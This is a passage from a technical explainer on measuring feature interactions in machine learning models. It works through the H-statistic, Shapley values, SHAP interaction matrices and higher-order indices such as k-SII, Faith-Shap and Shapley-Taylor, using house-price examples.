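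Friedman and Popescu foresaw this difficulty, noting that an interaction can be statistically clear and still have little influence on the model. They note that an analyst who wants only influential interactions can divide by the variation of the whole model instead. The house number and the door would then score about one ten-billionth. In the garden rule, the squared value for location and size would drop from 0.333 to 0.143, the same as for the group of three.

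Either correction is better than the original ratio for ranking the pairs within one model. Readers can also compare the unnormalised version with the size of a typical prediction, but comparing models whose outputs have different units requires a ratio. The original ratio remains useful for the narrower question of whether two separate curves adequately summarise what a pair of features does.

Removing the denominator doesn't correct errors in the numerator. When Inglis and colleagues made two of the additive features strongly correlated, the unnormalised version showed a moderate interaction between them, although the simulated outcome had none.

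### Values above 1

The H-statistic is a share, so it should not exceed 1, and it normally doesn't when the features are independent. It can exceed 1 when they are dependent, because the partial dependence functions average over feature combinations that may be absent from the data, while the formula sums only over the actual rows.

Suppose that a town has equal numbers of three kinds of house and no big houses in good locations. The model predicts 150, 250 and 200 for the existing houses, as before, and 600 for the kind that is missing. The joint effects of the three existing kinds are −50, +50 and 0, with a sum of squares of 5,000. The prediction of 600 does not enter this sum. It does enter both partial dependence functions, because computing the effect of size means making every house big, including those in good locations. The calculation then runs:

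| House | Joint effect | Location | Size | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad/small | −50 | −50 | −66.7 | +66.7 |
| Bad/big | +50 | −50 | +133.3 | −33.3 |
| Good/small | 0 | +100 | −66.7 | −33.3 |

The leftovers have a sum of squares of 6,667, so the squared statistic is 1.33. Because it exceeds 1, it cannot be read as a share. It is best treated as a warning that the model's behaviour at unobserved inputs dominates the result, which can happen when features are correlated. The same mechanism can distort values below 1, so a value in that range is weak evidence that the statistic is reliable.

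### Cost and sampling error

The H-statistic needs partial dependence values at every row, and each value is an average of predictions over the whole dataset. Molnar counts up to 2n² predictions for the pairwise statistic and up to 3n² for the one-against-all statistic, where n is the number of rows. With 10,000 rows, a single pair can take 200 million predictions.

Most software therefore works on a random sample of the rows. By default, hstats uses at most 500, which reduces the work for a pair to 500,000 predictions. It also computes pairwise values only for the features with the strongest overall interactions. With six features predicting house prices in Miami, the whole calculation took four seconds for boosted trees and, according to the hstats documentation, two minutes for a random forest. Inglis and colleagues used much smaller samples, and their calculations took about 16 seconds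 for 14 features with 30 rows, and 79 seconds for a random forest with 17 features and 20 rows.

Small samples make the result unstable. In an extreme case, a sample of three houses from the original table omits the big house in a good location. The squared statistic is then 0.148, twice the correct value, although the model is the same. Molnar recommends repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the values settle. This takes little effort and helps avoid misranking pairs whose scores are close.

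The H-statistic takes only simple arithmetic once the partial dependence functions are known, and for models made of decision trees, newer algorithms largely remove the need for sampling when computing them. A tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one prediction for each box, so a partial dependence value depends only on the share of rows that fall within the relevant limits. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that computes these shares once and then looks them up for each row to be explained. For trees of moderate depth, the running time then grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reports a further speed-up of up to six times on a dataset of 400,000 rows. Its method was also up to 100,000 times faster than scikit-learn, a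 widely used Python library, at computing one- and two-feature partial dependence.

An older shortcut for trees estimates the averages from the number of training rows that passed through each branch. Liu and colleagues prove that Shapley values computed this way can differ between two trees that make identical predictions. An H-statistic computed this way has the same weakness, because the shortcut approximates the partial dependence functions on which the statistic is built. For neural networks and other models without trees, analysts must still either sample the data or wait for the full computation.

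### Is the interaction real, and is it strong?

There is no agreed H-statistic value above which an interaction counts as strong. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that no guideline separates strong interactions from moderate or weak ones, and that the lack of a firm upper limit makes the problem worse. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, also find it unclear which values are high or low. In practice, researchers improvise. *VINE* used only the ranking of the values, while Inglis and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.08 for one model after looking at a histogram of its scores.

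The model's predictions show whether the model contains an interaction, but not whether the process that produced the data does. A statistical test can check whether the interaction is more than an accident of training.

Friedman and Popescu's own test asks how large H would be if the world were additive. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model that can contain only main effects, for example one made of trees with a single split each.
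2. Create an artificial dataset. Every row keeps its features, and its new outcome is the additive model's prediction plus the error that the additive model made on another, randomly chosen row.
3. Train the full model on the artificial data with exactly the same settings as the original, and compute H.
4. Repeat, and compare the original H with the collection of artificial ones.

In their examples, Friedman and Popescu repeat this ten times, subtract the average artificial H from the real one, and plot the result beside the standard deviation of the artificial values. Ten runs are enough for a rough comparison but not for a precise p-value. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes an R package that includes the test for rule ensembles. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a paper on magnetic fields for fusion devices, follows Friedman and Popescu's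 procedure to interpret its H values.

Molnar leaves the test out of his textbook because it requires a version of the model without interactions, which not every type of model allows. That objection seems too strict, since Friedman and Popescu write that one can estimate this additive model with other techniques, and that the approach then works for black-box models. The bigger difficulty is having to retrain the full model on every artificial dataset.

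Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, avoid the retraining. They compare the variance of the model's predictions before and after removing every interaction that involves the chosen features. The predictions without those interactions are a sum of partial dependence functions, so the test works with any model. For the house table, the variances are 8,750 and 8,125, and their difference, 625, is the variance of the interaction. To judge whether the difference could be zero, they write it as an average over the rows of a test dataset and divide it by its standard error. If there is no interaction, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level.

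On the house table, the test statistic is 1.39 for 100 houses spread evenly over the four kinds and 2.77 for 400, although the model and its interaction are the same. Significance here depends on the number of rows as well as on the interaction, so a p-value can't replace a measure of the interaction's strength, and a non-significant result does not show that the model is additive.

In Welchowski and Edelmann's simulations, the test mostly kept to its nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent. With random forests and dependent features, the rate rose slightly above that in larger samples when they tested two or three features at once. Between 200 and 400 rows were enough for the test to detect the simulated interactions in random forests 80 percent of the time. Interactions were harder to detect in linear models with many features, where a conventional test designed for such models did better.

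Friedman and Popescu analysed the same data on house values in Boston neighbourhoods as Welchowski and Edelmann, but their lists of interacting features only partly agree. Both lists include air pollution, the number of rooms and the ratio of pupils to teachers. Friedman and Popescu also found distance to employment centres and the share of lower-status residents, whereas Welchowski and Edelmann found the crime rate, access to highways and the property tax rate. The two pairs used different kinds of model and different tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Either way, a list of interacting features from one model is weak evidence about the housing market.

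Welchowski and Edelmann have a second version of their test that relates more directly to real outcomes. It measures whether removing the interactions makes predictions on new data worse. For Boston, the interactions of their six features reduced the squared error by 5.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.016. Most analysts would find this figure easier to use than an H value, because it shows how much the interactions improve predictions. Herbinger and colleagues offer another test for any model, based on random permutations.

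### The same H for opposite interactions

The formula squares the leftovers, which removes their sign. Take the house table and reverse the interaction, keeping the average and both main effects:

| | Small | Big | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Good location | 250 | 350 | 100 |

Size is now worth more in a bad location than in a good one, and the second difference is −100 instead of +100, but H is still 0.27. A buyer deciding where to pay for extra space would draw opposite conclusions from the two tables, and H doesn't show which one applies. It also doesn't show whether an interaction is spread evenly over the data or confined to a few unusual houses.

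The H-statistic measures the strength of an interaction but not its form, so analysts usually plot the partial dependence on both features for the pairs with high scores. In the Miami model, such plots show that the effect of a house's age weakens closer to the ocean. In Friedman and Popescu's Boston model, they show that predicted values rise sharply where the share of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centres are both very small.

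Plots can also reveal misleading scores. Inglis and colleagues examined a model of cervical cancer risk in which the number of sexual partners and the number of sexually transmitted diseases had a moderate unnormalised H, but the plotted surface for this pair was flat, with no sign of an interaction. Age and one particular infection had a relatively high score, but the age curves with and without the infection were parallel. An ordinary two-feature plot also includes the main effects, which can make a modest interaction hard to see. Inglis and colleagues suggest subtracting them and plotting F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂, the quantity that the H-statistic squares and sums. For the original house table, that plot would show +25 for good/big and bad/small and −25 for the other two combinations. For the reversed table, the signs would be swapped.

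## Shapley values and pairwise interaction values

The H-statistic measures how strongly two features interact across a whole dataset. Someone who asks why a model priced one house at 400 usually gets one number for location and one for size. These numbers are often Shapley values, which split the interaction equally between the two features.

The rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in *A value for n-person games* (1953) to work out what taking part in a game is worth to each player. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he explains it with players who join a group one at a time in random order. Each player receives the amount they add to the group's winnings by joining, and a player's value is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

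In one of his examples, some players own a left glove and others a right glove. A matched pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. With one owner of each kind, whoever joins second adds the whole dollar, so each player's value is 50 cents. The dollar is entirely an interaction, and the rule splits it equally. If a second left-glove owner joins, the right-glove owner's value rises to 67 cents and each left-glove owner's value is 17 cents.

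### A prediction as a game

To apply the rule to a model, we treat the features as players. The value of a group of features is the average prediction with only those features known, which is the model's partial dependence on them. (Correlated features make "known" ambiguous.) For the big house in a good location, with the four kinds of house equally common, the average prediction is 250 when no feature is known, 300 when only the location is known, 325 when only the size is known, and 400 when both are. The two features can join in two orders:

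| Order | Location adds | Size adds |
|---|---|---|
| Location, then size | 300 − 250 = 50 | 400 − 300 = 100 |
| Size, then location | 400 − 325 = 75 | 325 − 250 = 75 |
| Average | 62.5 | 87.5 |

The Shapley values are therefore 62.5 for location and 87.5 for size. They sum to 150, the difference between the prediction and the average. The order matters only because of the interaction, which adds 25 to the contribution of whichever feature comes second.

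For a model with M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the value of a group S, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over all groups that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the share of the M! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both shares are one half.

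Shapley derived the rule from a few conditions. The values must sum to what the whole group wins (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every group must get the same value (symmetry), and a player who never adds anything must get nothing (the dummy condition). If we add two games together, each player's values must add up too (additivity). Only one rule meets all these conditions, and we can see why in the house example. Leaving aside the starting value of 250, its game is the sum of three simpler games. In the first, location is worth 50. In the second, size is worth 75. In the third, the two features are worth 25 together and nothing separately. Size adds nothing in the first game, so location must get all 50, and size must likewise get all 75 in the second. The two features are interchangeable in the third game, so each must get 12.5.

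Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) state the general result in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on.

Averaging over all orders takes a lot of computation, and using a single order would take much less. But Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that a method that uses a single order can give a feature a smaller number when its effect grows. In their example, a small decision tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The average prediction is 20, so there are 60 points to explain for a patient with both symptoms. An older method for trees adds the features in the order in which the tree splits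 on them. Fever comes first and gets 20, which leaves 40 for cough. Now suppose the model predicts 10 more for anyone with a cough. The tree then splits on cough first, and cough's number falls to 25 although its effect on the prediction has grown. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. Shapley values have a property that Lundberg and colleagues call consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, the feature's number never falls.

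They also asked 34 people, not selected for knowledge of machine learning, to divide the 60 points between fever and cough. An equal split was the most common answer. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) ran a similar study with 33 people and twelve small cases, and the participants' consensus matched the Shapley values in all twelve. This is reasonable evidence that people find an equal split natural when dividing a joint effect between features. But participants could assign points only to single features, so neither study tested whether they would have preferred a separate entry for the combination.

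### What two numbers leave out

Suppose that a second model makes these predictions for the same four houses:

| | Small | Big | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad location | 100 | 275 | 175 |
| Good location | 225 | 400 | 175 |
| Gain from location | 125 | 125 | |

This model has no interaction. Its average is also 250, and its Shapley values for the big house in a good location are also 62.5 and 87.5. The owner of that house would get the same explanation from both models. But for a small house in a good location, an extension adds 175 to the price in this model and 200 in the original one.

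Bordt and von Luxburg note that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero while taking part in several interactions. If a garden had an interaction of +20 with location and −20 with size in some prediction, and no other effect, its Shapley value would be 10 − 10 = 0.

The loss comes only from interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for a model without interactions, Shapley values reproduce the main effects if one removes features by averaging over them, as above. They checked this on a generalized additive model of people's travel, and the values from a standard program matched the model's own curve almost exactly.

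An interaction can make a feature's Shapley value differ between cases in which the feature itself is the same, so an analyst who has many explanations can detect it. In the original house table, size has a Shapley value of 87.5 for the big house in a good location but only 62.5 for the big house in a bad one. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that this cannot happen in a linear model, where a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. In a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, Lundberg and colleagues found that a blood pressure of 180 added between 0.2 and 0.6 to the logarithm of the predicted risk. Most of this variation was associated with age, and high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. A single patient's explanation does not show this variation because it contains only one number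 for blood pressure.

Interactions also make it hard to use Shapley values to predict the effect of a change. If the small house in a good location becomes big, the prediction rises by 200. Size's Shapley value rises by only 175, from −87.5 to 87.5. The other 25 appears as a rise in location's Shapley value, from 37.5 to 62.5, even though the location is the same.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, give a more dramatic example. They trained a random forest on data about *Titanic* passengers that gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 percent chance of survival. When they added his ticket class before his age, class lowered the prediction by 7 percentage points. When they added it after his age, class raised the prediction by 48 points. Most second-class passengers were adults, so class affects the prediction differently once the passenger is known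 to be a child. The Shapley value of class was +24 points, an average over all orders that shows neither the fall nor the larger rise.

They suggest showing how much each number varies between orders. For the house, location would range from 50 to 75 and size from 75 to 100. Both ranges are 25 wide, which equals the interaction, so readers could at least see that an interaction exists. With more features, they could not see which features interact.

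### The pairwise index and the SHAP matrix

Shapley's rule measures what one feature adds to a group. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, extended the same kind of reasoning to groups of players. For a pair of features, their Shapley interaction index is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

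The sum runs over all groups S that contain neither feature. The second bracket is a second difference, like the one in the house table, but it uses average predictions instead of the predictions for four actual houses. The index averages this second difference over the groups of features that might already be known. With only two features, the only such group is the empty one, so the index is 400 − 300 − 325 + 250 = 25.

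Adding this number to the Shapley values would count the interaction twice, because they already contain it. The sum of 62.5, 87.5 and 25 is 175 instead of 150. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond TreeSHAP* that the index's values do not generally sum to the prediction, which is inconvenient for explaining models.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee solved this for pairs with SHAP interaction values. (SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", is the name that Lundberg and Lee gave to Shapley values for model predictions.) They arrange the numbers in a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. The index for each pair goes half into one off-diagonal cell and half into its mirror image:

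| | Location | Size | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Size | 12.5 | 75 | 87.5 |

Each row adds up to a Shapley value, and the four cells add up to 150. The diagonal cells contain what Lundberg and colleagues call main effects. They do not measure these directly but define them as what remains of a feature's Shapley value after subtracting the other cells in its row:

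main effect of i = φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ

For location this is 62.5 − 12.5 = 50, and for size it is 87.5 − 12.5 = 75. Both values match the functional ANOVA.

The matrix can reveal patterns that are hard to see in the Shapley values alone. In the mortality model, being male always raised the predicted risk, so the Shapley values for sex did not clearly show how its effect changed with age. A plot of the interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap between men and women was widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues think cardiovascular deaths among men could explain this, although the plot describes only the model.

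shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to a software package, gives another example, a predicted price of $454,000 for a California house near San Francisco. Longitude and latitude both have positive Shapley values, so a reader might think that being further north or south raises the price by itself. When the interaction between them is given its own value, latitude's contribution disappears. Longitude's remains large because it indicates how close a house is to the ocean. Latitude's Shapley value came from helping to identify the exact location in combination with longitude.

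These values used to be very slow to calculate. For a dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would take almost two days of processor time for the Shapley values and more than three years for the interaction values. Their algorithm for tree models avoids sampling. For each feature, it computes the Shapley values of the others twice, once with that feature known and once with it unknown, and takes half the difference. In the house example, size gets 100 if the location is known and 75 if it is unknown, so the interaction value is 12.5. But 333 features form 55,278 pairs, so an analyst still has to choose which ones to look at.

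### When the remainder is not a main effect

Because the diagonal is a remainder, errors in the rest of the matrix also change it. For example, the garden rule adds a bonus of 80 only for a big house in a good location with a garden. If the reference is a house that meets none of these conditions, the whole 80 is a three-way interaction.

The matrix has no cell for a group of three, so the 80 is spread over the cells for single features and pairs. The index for each pair is 40, the average of a second difference of 0 when the remaining feature is unknown and 80 when it is known. This is split equally between the pair's two off-diagonal cells, giving 20 in each. Each feature's Shapley value is 80/3, or 26.7, and subtracting two cells of 20 leaves −13.3 on the diagonal. The nine cells correctly add up to 80, but a reader would conclude that a garden by itself lowers the price by 13.3. The distortion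 is smaller when the reference is the average over eight equally common kinds of house, with diagonal cells of 8.3 compared with main effects of 10 in the functional ANOVA.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee describe the diagonal as a feature's impact "after all interaction effects have been removed". That is accurate if the model has no interactions among three or more features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the pairwise values then recover the model's terms, provided both are defined by removing features in the same way. If the model does have such interactions, the label "main effect" can mislead, and an analyst needs an index that also covers larger groups of features.

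### Four numbers for one interaction

A reader who looks at several explanations of the original house-price model may by now have met four different numbers for the interaction between location and size:

| Number | What it is | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Second difference of the four predictions | How much more does the model add for size in a good location than in a bad one? |
| 25 | Pairwise interaction index for the big house in a good location | How far is this prediction from the average plus both main effects? |
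| 12.5 | One off-diagonal cell of the SHAP matrix | How much of the interaction does each feature's Shapley value contain? |
| 0.27 | H-statistic | How strong is the interaction over the whole dataset, compared with the joint effect of the two features? |

All four are correct. The easiest mistake is to read one cell of the matrix as the whole interaction, which makes it look half as large as it is. Software differs in whether it splits an interaction across two cells. Bordt and von Luxburg propose values that list each pair once, so the same interaction appears as 25 in their format and as two cells of 12.5 in the SHAP matrix.

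H and the index for a single house can also move in opposite directions. In the town where only one house in ten has a good location, the second difference is still 100, but the index for the big house in a good location is 45 instead of 25, and each cell of the matrix is 22.5 instead of 12.5. H falls from 0.27 to 0.23, so someone who compared the two towns by H would conclude that the interaction had weakened, even though the index for this house almost doubled.

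### How often additive explanations leave out an interaction

Explanations that give one number per feature would do little harm if models rarely contained noticeable interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek tested how often such interactions occur, using 28 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome and fewer than 100 features. On each dataset they trained a random forest and three boosted-tree models, with maximum tree depths of one, two and three. They then explained 50 predictions from each model, for a total of 5,600 explanations.

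The iBreakDown method calculates how far each feature shifts the average prediction, and how much each pair adds beyond its two separate effects. It ranks these numbers by magnitude and works down the list. A pair enters the explanation as a single item only if neither of its features has entered already, so its interaction must be larger than both separate effects. For the big house in a good location, the ranking is 75, 50, 25, so iBreakDown would list size and location separately and report no interaction.

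Gosiewska and Biecek state that about 71 percent of the explanations contained interactions. The counts in their own tables give a much lower figure, 2,036 out of 5,600, or 36 percent:

| Model | Interactions it can contain | Explanations with a reported interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth 1 | None | 205 of 1,400 (15%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 2 | Pairs | 466 of 1,400 (33%) |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | Up to three features | 650 of 1,400 (46%) |
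| Random forest | No stated limit | 715 of 1,400 (51%) |

The method reports only large interactions, so even the lower figure is early evidence that additive explanations often simplify. The share also rises with the complexity of the interactions a model can contain, as expected if the method detects real interactions.

The models in the first row of the table, however, are made of depth-one trees, so they are additive and have no interactions, yet iBreakDown reported interactions for them on eight of the 28 datasets. On two of those datasets, one on spam and one on bank marketing, it reported at least four interactions in every explanation. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to correlations in the data.

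That explanation is doubtful if the method works as they describe it. They set a feature to a chosen value and average the predictions, leaving the other features as they are. For an additive function, this gives an interaction of exactly zero, however strongly the features are correlated. The output scale is another possible cause. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually add up effects on a logarithmic scale, and a model that is additive on that scale is generally not additive in probabilities. Whatever the cause, the false alarms suggest the counts for the other three models are partly inflated, while the strict ranking rule also makes them miss many smaller interactions. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that interactions are common in such explanations, but not a precise percentage.

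## Interactions among three or more features

An explanation that stops at pairs has to assign the effects of larger groups to single features or pairs. The SHAP matrix spread the garden rule's three-way bonus of 80 over cells for single features and pairs, so a garden seemed to lower the price by 13.3. Researchers have since proposed several indices for larger groups. All can be computed from the same complete list of effects, but they differ in how they shorten it.

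### The complete list

Let v(S) again be the model's output when only the features in the group S are known. The pure effect of S, which is what S adds beyond the smaller groups inside it, can be written as a single formula:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all groups T contained in S. For a pair it is the familiar second difference. For three features it is

m(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

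Mathematicians call m(S) the Möbius coefficient of S, and game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli and colleagues show that it equals the functional ANOVA term for S at the input being explained, provided both remove features in the same way. For the big house in a good location, with the average as reference, the coefficients are therefore 250, 50, 75 and 25.

For every set S, the pure effects of all groups inside S add up to exactly v(S), and no other list of effects has this property. The list has 2^p entries for p features, so ten features give 1,024 entries. Only 56 of these remain if the list stops at pairs, so an index that stops there needs a rule for handling the other 968.

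### One rule and four answers

Suppose a model labels a house as a luxury home, with an output of 1, if it is big, is in a good location, and has a garden and a garage. Otherwise it outputs 0. The reference is a house that meets none of these conditions. For a house that meets all four, v is 1 when all four features are known and 0 for every smaller group. The only non-zero entry in the complete list is a pure effect of 1 for the group of four. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4.

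If the explanation stops at pairs, it has no entry for the group of four. Natural extensions of Shapley's conditions (linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency) do not determine where the 1 should go. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that these conditions give a unique answer for single features but allow many for groups. Each index therefore needs a further condition.

**The Shapley interaction index** of Roubens and Grabisch drops efficiency and adds a recursive condition. The interaction of two features must equal the value of the first when the second is always present, minus its value when the second is absent. For a group of any size, the index is

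I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − |S|)! / (p − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T)

where T runs over all groups that share no feature with S, and Δ_S v(T) is the pure effect of S recalculated with the features in T already known. One can picture S as a single player who joins the others in random order. In the luxury rule, a pair adds something only if both other features have already joined. The pair comes last among three players in a third of all orders, so its index is 1/3. The four single features and six pairs then sum to 1 + 2 = 3, although the output is only 1.

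**k-SII** restores efficiency. Bordt and von Luxburg, who call these numbers n-Shapley values, keep the interaction index for groups at the cut-off k and correct the smaller groups each time k rises by one:

Φₖ(S) = Φₖ₋₁(S) + B × Σ I(S ∪ K)

The sum runs over all ways of enlarging S to a group of size k. B is a Bernoulli number, one of a fixed sequence of fractions. It is −1/2 when S is one feature short of size k, 1/6 when it is two short and 0 when it is three short. With k = 2, the formula gives the SHAP matrix with each pair listed once, and each feature in the luxury rule gets 1/4 − 1/2 × 3 × 1/3 = −1/4.

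*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) introduces the **Shapley-Taylor index**, which keeps efficiency and adds an "interaction distribution" condition. Under this condition, groups below the cut-off get no share of a larger group's pure interaction. Their entries are therefore pure effects, and interactions among groups larger than the cut-off are divided among the groups at the cut-off. A pair's value is its average second difference over random orders of all features, given the features that precede both members. In the luxury rule, this difference is 1 only if the pair takes the last two of the four places, which happens in one order out of six.

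**Faith-Shap** treats the explanation as an approximation. Tsai and colleagues look for the numbers E(T), for groups up to size k, that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]²

where the inner sum runs over the groups T inside S. The fit must be exact for the empty group and for all features together. They prove that only one choice of the weights μ gives an index that also meets all four of the extended Shapley conditions. For a group of s features, where s is neither 0 nor p, the weight is proportional to (p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)], where C(p, s) is the number of groups of that size.

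| Index, cut off at pairs | What sets it apart | Each feature | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Recursive condition, no efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| k-SII | Same pairs, corrected single features | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| Faith-Shap | Best weighted fit to all groups | −1/5 | 3/10 | −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | Pure effects below the cut-off | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

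The numbers for pairs are all averages of the pair's expected second difference. Suppose that each of the other two features is known with probability q. The pair's second difference is 1 only when both are known, which happens with probability q². The Shapley interaction index averages q² evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1, which gives 1/3. As Tsai and colleagues show, Faith-Shap gives more weight to middle values of q. For pairs the weight is 6q(1 − q), and the average is 3/10. The Shapley-Taylor weight is 2(1 − q), which is larger when the other features are less likely to be known, and the average is 1/6.

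### Negative numbers for effects that are zero

Adding a garage never lowers the model's output. A garage alone leaves the output at 0, and a garage added to the other three features raises it from 0 to 1. An owner who reads −1/4 beside "garage" will probably conclude that the garage counts against the house. If the owner demolished the garage for that reason, the house would lose its label.

The negative numbers come from the cut-off. Under k-SII the six pairs add up to 2, so the single features must total −1 for the sum to equal the output of 1. Under Faith-Shap the pairs add up to 1.8, which leaves −0.8 for the single features. The next table shows why a negative number can still belong to a good approximation, by comparing the model's output with the sum of the entries for the features known so far.

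| Features known | Model | Shapley values alone | k-SII | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As features are added, the output stays at zero and then jumps. Because the four features are interchangeable, values for single features and pairs can only produce a parabola in the number of features present, and the closest parabola dips below zero before it rises. With Faith-Shap's weights (1/4 for groups of one or three, 1/8 for pairs), the squared error is 0.138 for Faith-Shap, 0.146 for k-SII, 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.813 for Shapley values alone. The −1/5 is therefore a coefficient of a fitted curve, not the effect of a garage by itself, so "main effect" is the wrong label for it.

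k-SII and Faith-Shap, the two indices with negative entries, both assign −1/6 to each feature and 1/2 to each pair when a rule has three conditions. When a rule has ten, k-SII assigns −0.40 to each feature and Faith-Shap assigns −0.15, while the pure main effect is still zero.

Splitting each pair's number equally between its two features gives the Shapley value under all three efficient indices. For the garage, the sums are −1/4 + 1/2, −1/5 + 9/20 and 0 + 1/4, which all equal 1/4. The same holds for any model, because the equal split produces values that meet Shapley's original conditions. The indices therefore give each feature the same total and differ only in how much of it they report under pairs.

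### The designers' arguments

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the Shapley interaction index using a model that adds 1 for each of three features present, and c more if all three are. They expect main effects of 1 and a total interaction of c, and their index gives these values, with c/3 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs total 1.5c. Defining main effects as the remainder, as in the SHAP matrix, can make them negative. This objection holds even though the paper gives the wrong remainder, 1 − c/3. Its own formula gives 1 − c/6, so main effects turn negative when c exceeds 6, not 3.

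Their other main example is less convincing. In a majority vote among three people, the Shapley interaction index of every pair is zero, which they find unexpected because it takes two votes to win. But this zero is an average of +1 and −1. The second difference for a pair is +1 when the third person has not voted for the proposal, because both of the pair's votes are needed, and −1 when the third person has, because either vote is enough. They also call the index of −2 for all three voters non-intuitive, but that number is the pure effect of the group, and the Shapley-Taylor index is also −2 when its cut-off is three.

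Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample with eleven workers. A worker alone produces nothing. A larger team produces one unit per worker, minus 0.1 for every pair in it because some pairs do not cooperate. The values should therefore be about 1 for each worker and −0.1 for each pair, and Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each worker 0 because its value for a single feature depends only on what that worker produces alone. The values for the 55 pairs must then add up to the full team's output of 5.5, so each pair gets +0.1. A manager would conclude that working in pairs raises output when it actually lowers it. If the loss per pair is 0.2, the full team produces nothing and every Shapley-Taylor value is zero, although teams of two to ten all produce something.

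k-SII does only a little better here. It gives each worker 0.5 and each pair 0 in the first case, and 0.5 and −0.1 in the second. The exception for lone workers adds 0.1 to the average second difference, which hides the loss completely when the loss is 0.1.

Each team of designers chose examples that suit its own index. In the workers' example, a single player's behaviour is a poor guide to larger groups, so pure effects mislead. In the luxury rule, a garage does nothing by itself, and its pure effect of zero correctly reflects this. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers at the cut-off mix interactions of different sizes, and that raising the cut-off reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation. The choice of index should depend on the question. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to know what single features do alone. Faith-Shap suits one who will use the numbers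 together to estimate the output for other groups of features. k-SII suits one who wants a pair's interaction averaged evenly over how many other features are known.

### Matching the cut-off to the model

The disagreement disappears when the cut-off is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg call a function a generalized additive model of order n if it is a sum of parts that each use at most n features. They prove that k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pure effects exactly for such a function if the cut-off is at least n and features are removed by averaging over them. A cut-off of two is therefore enough for the house table, while the garden rule needs three and the luxury rule needs four.

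For the luxury rule, raising the cut-off changes the k-SII numbers as follows:

| Cut-off | Each feature | Each pair | Each group of three | Group of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row sums to 1. At a cut-off of three, the misleading negative number is on the pairs instead of the single features. A reader who sees only one row cannot tell whether it describes the model exactly, because different functions can have the same k-SII values until the cut-off reaches the number of features. Comparing two rows helps because, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out, the numbers change between two cut-offs only if the model contains interactions among more features than the lower cut-off.

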